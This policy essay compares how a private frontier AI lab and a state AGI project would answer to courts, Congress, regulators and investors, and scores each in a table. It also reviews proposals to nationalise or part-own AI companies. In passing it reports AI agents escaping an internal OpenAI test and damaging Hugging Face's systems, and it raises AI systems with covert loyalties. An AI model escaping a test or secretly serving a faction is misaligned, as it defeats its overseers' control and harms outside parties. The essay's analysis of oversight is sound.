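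OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have left its non-profit parent mainly giving out grants. Campaigners, former employees and people in the charity sector objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company said the non-profit would stay in control. Public pressure helped, but the attorneys general could have sued to block the plan, which gave OpenAI a reason to listen to its critics.

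Since October 2025 the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has held 26% of the company. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Terms published by Delaware's attorney general bar the company's directors from considering shareholders' profits when they make decisions about safety and security.

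Through these undertakings, OpenAI has made a formal promise about safety to an elected official outside the company, which Anthropic has not done. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without asking anyone, whereas OpenAI would have to explain itself to the attorney general if it dissolved its safety committee. However, an attorney general supervises from a distance and may not learn that the committee has failed to step in when it should have.

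Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which should help him stay independent. But Altman or someone he designates makes the first decision on whether a model is safe to release, so the committee has to be willing to overrule that decision. In November 2026 California sued both the foundation and the company over the break-in, so a court may examine how well the foundation supervised the company.

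Google DeepMind has no comparable body. Alphabet owns it outright, and Alphabet's two founders hold about half of the parent company's votes through special shares. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

### What a shareholder could do after a safety failure

If one of Anthropic's models caused a serious accident and an ordinary investor thought the managers had been reckless, Delaware and federal law would give her several options, none of them strong.

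| Option | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Sell her shares | The price would probably have fallen already |
| Vote against directors or propose a resolution | The trust elects most directors, and the founders can usually outvote everyone else on other matters |
| Sue because the company misled investors | She would need a false or misleading statement, and the filing warned of the danger |
| Sue the directors for failing to supervise | Courts require something close to bad faith, and any damages go to the company |
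| Sue because the board failed to balance the interests it must consider | She and her allies would need about $2 million of shares, and courts defer to informed directors who have no conflict of interest |

A suit over misleading statements might succeed if managers had hidden a known problem. It would be harder to show that investors did not know AI could be dangerous. The filing describes risks over more than 90 pages, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

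After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to supervise safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers then paid Boeing $237.5 million in a settlement. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, which is good practice but would make a similar claim harder to win, even if the committee had done little.

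Investors have more power as a group, because Anthropic needs their money. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand at the time of the filing but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Managers know that a collapse in the share price would make new capital more expensive. How this pressure affects safety depends on what investors fear, and they might punish an expensive delay that prevented a fatal accident as readily as the accident itself.

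Amazon holds shares without ordinary votes, but in June 2026 a warning from its researchers led the government to restrict Fable 5. The researchers had the technical skill to find a fault and officials willing to listen, which helped them far more than a vote would have.

### Mulgan's comparison of companies and public bodies

Mulgan (2000) wrote *Comparing Accountability in the Public and Private Sectors* when governments were handing more public services to companies. He concluded that companies are more accountable for their "bottom line", while public bodies generally face stricter demands, especially over process and general policy. A company answers mainly to its owners for its results, whereas a government department also has to show citizens that it followed a fair and open procedure.

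Mulgan (2001) argues in *The accountability of Community Sector Agencies* that "the clearer the end, the less accountability for means." Profit is a fairly clear goal, so owners can judge a company by its results and leave managers free to choose their methods. People disagree about what the public interest requires, so they insist at least on an acceptable way of deciding. Customers can complain about what they bought but normally have no right to question a company's general policy.

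This reasoning assumes that a company's results capture most of what matters about its conduct, which isn't true of a frontier lab. OpenAI's test in July could have gone on for months without affecting its revenue, because the danger came from how the company ran the test and fell on an outside business. Owners who looked only at profits would have had no reason to ask about it. The law already makes exceptions of this kind, such as the rules on health and safety at work that Mulgan mentions.

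Anthropic and OpenAI fit Mulgan's private category badly for another reason. Both have adopted goals about benefiting humanity, which are at least as open to dispute as the public interest. On Mulgan's principle, they should owe a stricter account of how they make decisions, but neither has accepted the public scrutiny that a government department faces. They look more like the charities in the 2001 paper, which pursue contested goals with little outside examination. Mulgan found charities to be the least accountable of the three sectors. A lab that asks the public to trust its mission is asking to be judged by its intentions, which is how Goodin, in *Democratic Accountability*, describes the accountability of non-profits. In Goodin's account, the state answers for its actions and companies for their results.

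The state project would also fit Mulgan's public category badly. Citizens hold a department to account for the procedures it follows through freedom of information requests, published audits and ombudsmen, and secrecy would remove most of these. American law, for example, exempts properly classified documents from freedom of information requests. A classified project would have no profits for owners to judge, and citizens could not see its procedures.

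### A budget in place of a market

A state project would have no shareholders and might have no paying customers, so Congress's annual decision on its budget would have to take the place of market pressure. A British government review in 2001 gave reasons for holding public money to stricter accountability than private money. One reason, which Lonsdale quotes in a study of state auditors, was that the state often raises the money by compulsion. Another was that accountability substitutes for the competition that most public bodies do not face.

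Congress's control over a state AGI project's budget is an imperfect substitute for the pressure customers put on a private lab. A company that disappoints its customers loses revenue whether or not anyone admits the failure, but a public agency can present a failure as proof that it needs more money. Congress also decides on the whole budget at once, while thousands of customers can each show their dissatisfaction by leaving.

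Congress could recreate some customer pressure inside the government by giving each agency its own money for AI and letting it choose between the state project's model and a private lab's. The project would notice when agencies switched to the lab, which would encourage it to make its product useful and reliable. This would not protect people outside the government whom a test might harm.

The public can sometimes influence a secretive programme through its budget. In 2002 the press reported on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. After a public outcry over privacy, Congress cut off its funding in September 2003. But a classified part of the same legislation let some of the work continue at other agencies under different names, and campaigners could not check whether the government had complied.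 The programme had begun in the open, with its own website, so journalists knew what to ask about. They might hear of a classified AGI project only through a leak, and no outside index could score a model that nobody outside the government could examine.

### Whom Americans trust with AI

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In the same survey, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

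The public may distrust the government as a regulator but still trust some public bodies to build AI. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, about half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI. About as many had that confidence in university researchers, compared with 44% for technology companies. The military's lead over companies was small, and the survey predated ChatGPT. Neither survey asked people to choose between a private lab and a state AGI project. Both also took place before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and the break-in at Hugging Face, either of which could have changed people's answers.

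## Comparing the two developers and finding the gaps

To compare the private lab with the state project, an analyst has to judge each relation of accountability separately, and in the same way for both developers. Opinion surveys don't do this, because they record how people feel about companies and the government in general. *The Accountability Cube* (Brandsma and Schillemans, 2013) proposes a tool for measuring how intense such a relation is, and applies it to Dutch and Danish civil servants involved in European decision-making. The cube's three dimensions are how much information the forum gets, how thoroughly it discusses that information with the actor, and what consequences it can bring about. These condense Bovens's seven elements. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) treats the same three as essential to any working relation.

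### Scoring a relation

A simple scale, which is not part of the original cube, makes it easier to compare many relations. Each dimension scores:

- 0 if it is missing, or if the developer can withhold it at will;
- 1 if the forum has some right to it, with serious limits;
- 2 if the forum can rely on it.

The result is the lowest of the three scores:

result = min(information, discussion, consequences)

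Averaging the scores would hide a missing element. A forum with full information and discussion but no possible consequences would average 1.3 out of 2, although by Bovens's definition the developer is only handing over information. Bovens treats whether a relation is accountability as a yes-or-no question and its adequacy as a matter of degree. A result of 0 therefore means that the relation is not accountability, while 1 and 2 indicate how strong it is.

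The scores also depend on the developer's conduct. The scores below are for a case in which agents escape from an internal test and damage another company's systems, and the damage has become public. They rate the strongest forum of each type on its legal powers in December 2026, because nobody can observe how a forum would use its powers over a project that does not exist.

The California court hearing the attorney general's suit against OpenAI can order the company to produce documents and make managers testify under oath, so information scores 2. Lawyers can cross-examine the managers and OpenAI can defend itself, so discussion also scores 2. The judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, but the suit relies on general laws that no court has yet applied to an AI test, and the penalties could be small. Consequences therefore score 1, and so does the relation.

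If the same thing happened in a military AGI project, the Pentagon's inspector general would have a right to the records, but the secretary of defense could stop the inquiry on national security grounds, so information scores 1. An inspector general who is allowed to continue can question officials at length, so discussion scores 2. The office can only recommend changes, which the secretary or Congress may ignore. Bovens accepts consequences that come from another body, so consequences score 1 rather than 0. The result is 1, the same as for the court, but the weakness here is the inspector general's lack of independence rather than the lack of a settled legal standard.

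The table gives illustrative scores for all six types. The numbers in brackets are for information, discussion and consequences, in that order.

| Type | Private lab | State project |
|---|---|---|
| Political | **1** (1, 1, 1): a committee of Congress can compel evidence if its majority agrees, but lasting consequences need a new law | **1** (1, 2, 2): the president can ask anything and dismiss anyone, but knows mainly what the project reports |
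| Legal | **1** (2, 2, 1): a court can get the evidence, but the law is unsettled | **0** (0, 1, 1): the government can claim that the evidence is secret |
| Administrative | **1** (1, 1, 2): the European Commission can impose large fines, but its authority over research is in doubt | **1** (1, 2, 1): an inspector general can investigate, but cannot give orders |
| Professional | **0** (1, 1, 0): evaluators have some agreed access, but nobody can discipline the developer | **0** (1, 1, 0): scientists with clearance can review the work, but cannot discipline the project |
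| Social | **0** (1, 0, 1): the press can embarrass the company, which need not answer questions | **0** (0, 0, 1): a leak could cause an outcry, but the public has no right to the facts |
| Market | **1** (1, 1, 1): investors and large customers can ask questions and withdraw money | **0** (0, 0, 0): the project has no owners or paying customers |

The private lab's scores add up to 4 and the state project's to 2, but other analysts could reasonably choose different numbers. If the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers the test, the lab would lose its point for administrative accountability. If a judge examined the project's secrets in private and let a lawsuit continue, the project would gain a point for legal accountability. With both changes, each developer would have 3.

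### Totals, unused powers and shared weaknesses

Even if everyone agreed on the scores, the totals would be of little use, because adding them up treats the types of accountability as interchangeable, which Lindberg warned against. If the state project harms a company that cannot sue, the president's power to dismiss the project's director does not help that company. Adding up the scores also gives market accountability the same weight as legal accountability, although market pressure may do little for safety. Bovens and colleagues allow an assessor to add up scores to compare similar bodies on one standard. They do not think this can produce a final verdict, because the weight an assessor gives to each standard reflects the assessor's ideology.

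Scoring forums on their legal powers also overrates those that don't use them. Brandsma, in *Accounting for input in comitology committees* (2010), surveyed and interviewed the superiors of Dutch and Danish officials who sat on committees overseeing the European Commission's detailed rules. The superiors could generally punish these officials, but rarely looked closely at what the officials had done in Brussels or discussed it with them. They would therefore score well on consequences but badly on the other criteria.

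Bovens and colleagues found something similar in the supervisory boards of eight Dutch government agencies. The boards could demand access to an agency's records and buildings, and some could question employees in closed meetings, but they hardly ever used these powers. They met about once every two months and acted mostly as advisers to the managers. In 2004 the social security agency UWV caused a scandal by overspending on its new headquarters. Its board had approved general guidelines for the move but had not checked whether managers followed them. A lab's safety committee could fail in the same way if its members come to see themselves as the managers' advisers.

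OpenAI's political accountability score would probably fall to 0 if it were based on practice, because members of Congress asked for records after the break-in and got little. *Account-Holding Intensity in the EU Accountability Landscape* (Leidorf-Tidå and de Boer, 2022) measures how often and how diligently forums hold EU agencies to account. An analyst could do the same for the labs by counting hearings, subpoenas and follow-up questions. For the state project, the nearest substitute for these counts is the record of similar programmes. The atomic bomb project is a discouraging precedent, because only seven members of Congress were briefed on it in 1944.

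The table also doesn't show whether several forums might all miss the same failure. Suppose each of four forums has a 50% chance of missing a serious failure. If their chances are independent, all four will miss it one time in 16. If one person decides whether any of them investigates, all four will miss it half the time. A state project would be closer to the second case, because the president could dismiss the department's head, its inspector general and the leaders of most regulators, and also controls the Justice Department. Congress and the courts are independent of the president, but they would get much of their information from people who are not.

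The private lab's four main forums (Congress, a California court, the European Commission and investors) have no common superior, and each can act without the others' permission. But they rely on the same evidence, because most of what anyone knows about OpenAI's test comes from OpenAI's own records. If those records are wrong or incomplete, all four forums may be misled.

### Before and after the damage

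The table assumes that the damage is already public. On 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's staff advised that the test could continue, no outsider had been hurt or knew of the alert. Congress could have demanded documents but had no reason to. California's attorney general could have acted on a breach of OpenAI's safety framework, but only after hearing about it, perhaps from an employee. Investors and customers didn't know about the alert either. The European Commission might have asked about OpenAI's testing in general, if the research exemption allowed it. All of the lab's other results would have been 0.

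In a state project, the department's head and the inspector general would have a right to the records before anything went wrong, so the project would keep its scores of 1 for political and administrative accountability. The state project scores higher for accountability before the damage, and the private lab scores higher afterwards.

The state project's advantage in accountability before any damage occurs depends on someone looking, and the Dutch boards show how easily people with access can fail to look. Even so, the comparison helps to locate each developer's main accountability gap, meaning conduct for which no forum can obtain an account, question it and bring consequences. The private lab's gap is in internal testing that has not yet hurt anyone. The state project's gap comes after an accident, when the victim may have no forum that must hear the complaint. Congress and an inspector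 general can choose to investigate, but a victim cannot force them to.

### Bovens's three standards

Whether these gaps are tolerable depends on the purpose of accountability. Bovens offers three standards, which he calls the democratic, constitutional and learning perspectives.

By the democratic standard, accountability should let voters and their representatives find out what an organisation is doing and make it change course. The state project does better here because the president and Congress could each stop a training run directly, whereas stopping a private lab would normally take a new law. Much of this advantage would disappear if only a handful of legislators knew about the project.

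Under the **constitutional** standard, forums need enough investigative power to discover abuse of power and strong enough sanctions to deter it. The tradition behind it, which includes Locke and Montesquieu, is mainly about restraining the executive. A state project would give the executive direct control of a very powerful technology, along with the power to dismiss many of the people meant to oversee it. The private lab does better, partly because a company can resist the government in court, as Anthropic did. But a company can also abuse power, and one that works closely with the government may extend the executive's reach instead of limiting it.

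By the **learning** standard, accountability should help an organisation do its job better. This requires accurate, timely feedback from a forum strong enough for managers to take seriously and safe enough for staff to admit mistakes. The private lab seems slightly ahead, because OpenAI tightened its procedures and published a good deal about the break-in, so other developers could learn from it. But lawsuits and the dismissal of researchers who had dealt with outsiders give its staff reasons to say less next time. A state project would be safe from most lawsuits, which could make it easier to admit errors internally, but secrecy would keep the lessons from other developers.

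An arrangement that does well by one standard may do badly by another. When judges strike down a law, they may prevent an abuse of power, but they also overrule the voters' representatives. Strict controls against corruption can make officials so attached to procedure that they stop learning. The same could happen in AI if a regulator punished every escape from a test, because staff would have a reason to define "escape" narrowly. So even if two people agree on every fact in the table, one who mainly fears unelected executives will tend to prefer the state project, while one who mainly fears a president with exclusive control of AGI will tend to prefer the private lab.

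### Overload and Koppell's disorder

An organisation can also face too much accountability. Bovens and colleagues describe four signs of this: the demands take up an extraordinary amount of time, the criteria contradict each other, the standards go far beyond good practice, and the standards encourage people to evade them or pursue the wrong goals.

Private labs already show some of these signs. Nonprofits have asked a court to halt the labs' work, while subscribers accuse some of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. Eight states want OpenAI to guarantee that any self-improving models share human values, which no developer knows how to do. California's SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague safety frameworks.

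A lab can have an accountability overload and a deficit at the same time, although Bovens and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a scale. It may face many competing demands about a product it has released and almost none about a test it is running. Another review of finished products would worsen the overload without closing the gap in accountability for internal tests.

Jonathan Koppell studied contradictory demands in 2005 at ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. He identified five meanings of accountability, each with its own question:

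- Transparency: did the organisation reveal the facts about its performance?
- Liability: did it face consequences?
- Controllability: did it do what the body in charge of it wanted?
- Responsibility: did it follow the rules?
- Responsiveness: did it meet people's needs and demands?

ICANN was a private body working under an agreement with the US Commerce Department, but it also had to satisfy foreign governments, domain-name companies, engineers and ordinary internet users. In 2000 it let users around the world elect five of its directors, then abolished those seats two years later. Koppell argued that an organisation which tries to be accountable in every sense may develop "multiple accountabilities disorder", switching between meanings of accountability and failing at all of them.

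Bovens objects that Koppell's five dimensions of accountability cannot be measured on one scale. He argues that transparency helps accountability work but is not part of it, and that responsiveness is a standard for judging conduct. This is a fair criticism of the list as a definition, but Koppell's diagnosis does not depend on that definition. A lab cannot satisfy all its critics if some use "accountable" to mean obedient to the government, others open with the public, and others useful to customers.

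Koppell also studied government-sponsored enterprises, private companies that Congress created for public purposes. He concluded that they had "the resources, ability and position effectively to control their own controllers", in a passage that Bovens and colleagues quote. A frontier lab on which the armed forces depend could be in a similar position, answering to many forums but having little to fear from them.

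### Experiments on accountability and judgement

In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock tested whether people think better about issues such as capital punishment when they expect to explain their views. People who expected to justify themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their views towards those of their audience. When people did not know their audience's views, they thought in more complex ways and weighed more considerations on both sides. In a later study by Tetlock and two colleagues, people who had committed to a position before explaining it tended to defend it instead.

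Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people know about it before they form an opinion, and when the audience:

- has views that they do not know;
- cares about accuracy;
- cares about how they decide, rather than only about the result;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

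Under other conditions, accountability may have no effect or may strengthen a bias. In 2019 Marija Aleksovska, Thomas Schillemans and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen published a systematic review of five decades of research on accountability's effects. Most of the studies came from outside public administration, and many of the experiments asked individuals to make small decisions with little at stake, so they are weak evidence about how a company or government department makes large decisions.

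Still, they suggest why a boss may be a poor forum for safety decisions. Staff at a private lab usually know that executives want to release a model, and staff at a state project would know what the president wanted. Both would be tempted to give the expected answer. They would probably make better decisions if they answered to a reviewer whose leanings they could not predict and who had told them in advance that she would examine their reasoning. She should also judge the decision of 27 June by what the staff knew that day, because judged only by its results, it would have seemed fine for the next two weeks.

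### Ackerman's case for nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He argues that most people "have no visibility into the labs", so they cannot tell whether warnings of human extinction are sincere or a way to attract investors. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he describes nationalisation as a question of sovereignty. He wants the government to take the companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

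Part of his evidence is weak. He says Anthropic would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because it supports a bill that would let regulators block a model only above that threshold. But the threshold would not make smaller accidents lawful, and victims could still sue. His complaint about visibility is stronger, since the lab's largest gap is in tests that outsiders know nothing about. The democratic standard also supports him, because voters can replace a president but not the head of OpenAI.

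However, the public would see even less of a classified state project, and the president can already use the Defense Production Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Pete Hegseth threatened to use it in February during his dispute with Anthropic. Ackerman wants to use the same law against the companies, but it could have removed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Ackerman would presumably like to keep. Seizing the companies without payment would also violate the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

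Ackerman could answer that he wants public control, not control by this president. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) develops that idea by proposing to turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. An open laboratory of this kind could score better in the table than the state project, especially on social and professional accountability. But the improvement would come from its openness, which a statute would have to protect against later governments.

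Some on the left think that ownership is the wrong issue. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI serves to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that nationalising it would not change this. A public agency could answer every question from Congress and still use AI for purposes that workers oppose. Accountability lets people challenge those purposes but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

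### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, argues that government ownership would make technical decisions political. Companies, he says, would try to please officials instead of customers, and officials could influence what AI models tell the public. He cites reports by the OECD that state-owned companies suffer from political interference, "unclear lines of responsibility" and a lack of accountability. He also notes that the Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

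The constitutional standard supports much of this. An official who both owns and supervises a company has a reason to excuse its failures, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. The steel plant is a less clear example. By the democratic standard, an elected government was answering to voters who wanted to keep the plant open, though investors may see political interference. Thierer needs a further argument that political influence over AI is worse than over steel, and his point about speech provides one. A government that can shape what a widely used model says may weaken the public debate through which voters hold it to account.

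The best reply to Thierer is that private ownership has not kept politics out of AI. The government owned no part of Anthropic when it forced the company to withdraw Fable 5, or when it tried to exclude it from military supply chains. Competition is also a poor substitute for oversight of internal tests, because customers cannot punish a danger they do not know about. Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation as an alternative to ownership. That concession matters because the private lab's scores for legal and administrative accountability come from the actions of public authorities, not the market.

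### Hadshar and Davidson on a single project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue more specifically in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that if Western governments merged AGI development into one project, fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. They worry especially about AI systems with secret loyalties, which covertly serve a particular person or group. They also argue that a single project would probably become more closely tied to the government than several competing ones, because there is only one president, with limited attention.

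Events in 2026 offer some evidence that rivals help hold a private lab to account. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models, found the problem that led to the restriction of Fable 5. After the break-in at Hugging Face, executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for details. But rivals can examine a released model much more easily than an internal test, and they did not discover OpenAI's escaped agents in June. Companies may also avoid drawing attention to a competitor's problems if they have similar ones, since regulators might then look at them too. Rivals therefore do more to expose faults in products than to close the private lab's main gap.

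Competition also gives each company a reason to hurry. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge this, but think regulation could limit the damage and companies may also compete to look safer. They say it is very unclear whether merging the projects would be good or bad, and that their best guess, "probably net bad", could easily be wrong. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

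The strongest objection is that expert critics do not have to work for rival companies. The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, and their scientists review each other's work. A state AGI project could also maintain two teams and reward each for finding the other's mistakes. Hadshar and Davidson answer that checks inside a single project are a matter of policy, so the people in charge can abandon them. A rival company does not need the project's permission to exist, but Los Alamos and Livermore both get most of their money from the same department.

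## Mixed public and private designs

Most current proposals fall between a private lab and a classified state project. Some would give the state shares in AI companies or a veto over their decisions. Others would put the state in charge but subject it to checks. A design closes the private lab's main gap if someone can question the developer about a dangerous test before it hurts anyone, and it avoids the state project's main gap if people who do get hurt still have a forum that must hear them.

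### Senator Sanders's sovereign wealth fund

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, such as the one where Norway saves its oil income. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts would pay a one-time tax in stock, which would leave the fund with half of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury. Companies that also do other business would have to separate it from their AI business within 90 days. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, bases the $7 trillion estimate on current share values.

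An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would vote the shares. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets these rules for its seven members:

- The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but he must choose from lists that congressional leaders submit. The Senate majority leader supplies the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House supplies the other three.
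- Five seats are reserved for particular backgrounds: labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security.
- No more than four members may belong to one party, and each serves for five years.
- Members may not own AI stock, may not have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, and may not join one for five years afterwards.
- The president may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

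The commission would also place directors on each company's board. Directors of an American company can normally inspect its internal records, so a director chosen by the commission could have asked OpenAI about the alert of 27 June while the test was still running. No public body now has this access to a private lab. With half of the votes, the commission could block a decision but not impose one, which fits the aim Sanders stated in his article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

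The tax would apply to each class of stock separately, so Anthropic would apparently have to give the fund a second share of the special class that its trust uses to elect most of the board. The trust and the fund would then have to agree on who fills those seats.

Sanders told reporters that the commission's decisions "will be accountable to the public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. It would also have to report each year on the positions taken by commissioners who sit on company boards, but another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards. Unless Congress resolves this conflict, the directors who learn most about a company's tests would not have to publish anything about their actions. Shareholders could not sue them for putting public goals ahead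 of profit. An outsider such as Hugging Face could still sue the company, so the bill would not create the gap in legal recourse that victims of a state project would face.

The commission would be less independent than its name suggests. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the removal clause that the Supreme Court struck down in *Slaughter*, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. The bill's removal clause has the same wording, so a president could probably dismiss a commissioner for voting to hold back a model the president wanted. The president would still have to pick the replacement from a congressional leader's list and win the Senate's consent.

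The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed one sponsor and no further action. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

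### Whether the state can regulate companies it owns

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier criticised the plan ten days before the bill appeared. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government which profits from AI companies will want to protect those profits. It might relax regulation, hold back competitors and encourage people to use AI where it does not belong. If the chipmaker Nvidia's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, they write, the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors would. They blame Norway's financial dependence on oil companies for holding back its climate policy. They also think AI executives support public stakes because they expect favourable policies in return.

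They would share the wealth through taxes, such as a tax on data centres' energy use, and influence the technology through a "public option", in which public institutions would build AI models to compete with those of private companies. Their example is Apertus, a language model from Swiss universities and public researchers. It does not seriously compete with the best American models on performance, but it is far more open.

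A defender of the bill can reply that a government already has a financial interest in every company it taxes. Washington collects 21% of corporate profits, so it gains when a lab profits. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, and would depend on oil even if it owned no shares. A tax on data centres' energy would also raise more money as the industry grew. If all such income creates a conflict of interest, what matters is how much the people who make decisions depend on it.

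The commissioners would depend very little on the AI companies' value. They could own no AI stock, and the bill tells them to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment as well as financial solvency. Congress would depend on it more, because the bill authorises yearly spending of 5% of the fund's market value. At $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. A safety law that halved the companies' value would also halve the sum available for those payments, and the legislators voting on it would know that. The money is supposed to come from dividends, but Sanders concedes that many AI companies are not yet profitable, which would give voters a further reason to want profits soon.

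Schneier and his co-author are therefore right about Congress but less convincing about the commission. A revised bill could weaken the conflict by fixing the payments in advance, so that they don't depend on the stock's value.

The smaller stakes under discussion create the same conflict of interest and offer less oversight. In early July, days after the government had delayed GPT-5.6, reports emerged that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. According to Tom's Hardware, the plan would have included Google, Meta and Anthropic, though none had indicated that it would take part. The talks were very preliminary, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would gain a vested interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a release. A 5% shareholder can seldom block a company's decisions, so the public would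 get some money but almost no new right to question the company.

The US government has already taken stakes in other industries. It holds 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and took shares in nine quantum computer developers, including IBM, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). American Action Forum counts more than a dozen companies and says the administration used existing laws such as the Defense Production Act or converted government loans into shares. Congress therefore did not have to approve each purchase. Fortune (2026) reported that the income goes to the government without any set purpose.

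The U.S. government holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government veto the start of a large training run. The share need not pay dividends, so it would avoid most of the conflict that worries Schneier. But unless a statute said otherwise, the president's officials would control the veto and would not have to explain why they had or had not used it.

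### How Fannie Mae answered to its overseers

The United States has long had partly public companies. In 1938 the government set up Fannie Mae to support mortgage lending, and in 1968 Fannie Mae became a company with private shareholders. It kept a public mission, and investors assumed that the government would rescue it. The president appointed five of its 18 directors, but they owed shareholders the same duties as the other directors did.

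Jonathan Koppell's *The Politics of Quasi-Government* (2003) compares public-private hybrids with ordinary government agencies in housing, export promotion and international development. Koppell found that politicians had more trouble controlling the hybrids. Officials could not direct them as they would a government agency and had to regulate them from outside, as they would a private company. One hybrid, Fannie Mae, also had the money and political connections to influence the rules it had to follow.

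Fannie Mae's main safety regulator, which Congress created in 1992, needed Congress to approve its budget every year. In 2004 the regulator was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts. It reported in 2006 that the company's lobbyists had tried to get Congress to cut the regulator's budget until its director was replaced. The regulator also accused senior managers of manipulating earnings to collect bonuses, and Fannie Mae paid $400 million in penalties.

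In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and its sister company, Freddie Mac, and eventually put about $190 billion into them. A new agency both regulated the companies and ran them. In 2021, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the agency's director at will. In March 2025 a new director made himself chairman of both companies' boards, so he was overseeing boards that he led.

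Sanders's bill avoids two of the weaknesses in this arrangement. Its directors could put public goals first, which Fannie Mae's public directors could not freely do, and the commission's money would come from the fund, so lobbyists could not threaten it through the yearly budget. The bill does less to reduce the expectation of a rescue, because it forbids using the fund to save a failing AI company but a later Congress could find the money elsewhere. Fannie Mae's failures were financial, so they are weak evidence of whether public directors would notice a dangerous test. They are better evidence about political influence, since large AI companies can also afford many lobbyists.

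### Government control without ownership

The government can also gain control of a lab gradually while the lab's owners keep all their shares, which some researchers call soft nationalisation. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the US government usually owns no part of defence companies but has a great deal of power over them. It is their main customer, decides who may have security clearance, restricts what they share with foreigners and can make them fill its orders first. It also stations its own employees in their plants to check quality and compliance.

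A government employee stationed at OpenAI could have seen the alert of 27 June. Soft nationalisation could therefore close the private lab's main accountability gap without changing its ownership, as long as officials look at internal tests as well as finished products. People harmed by the company could still sue it, although secrecy could obstruct their lawsuits if the work became classified.

The drawback is that outsiders may not know who made a decision. It was never clear whether OpenAI or the government had the final say over the first customers for GPT-5.6, so a business that failed to get early access could not have known whether to complain to OpenAI or the Commerce Department. Either one could respond to criticism by blaming the other. Bovens's problem of many hands usually arises within one organisation, but here it would extend across two, each accountable to different forums.

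Courts have struggled with the same problem on social media. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that two states and five individuals had no standing to sue federal officials for allegedly pressing platforms to remove posts, largely because they had not shown that the platforms acted on that pressure rather than on their own judgement. Someone harmed by an informal request to an AI lab would have similar trouble. A formal order is easier to challenge, which is one reason Anthropic could take the Department of War to court.

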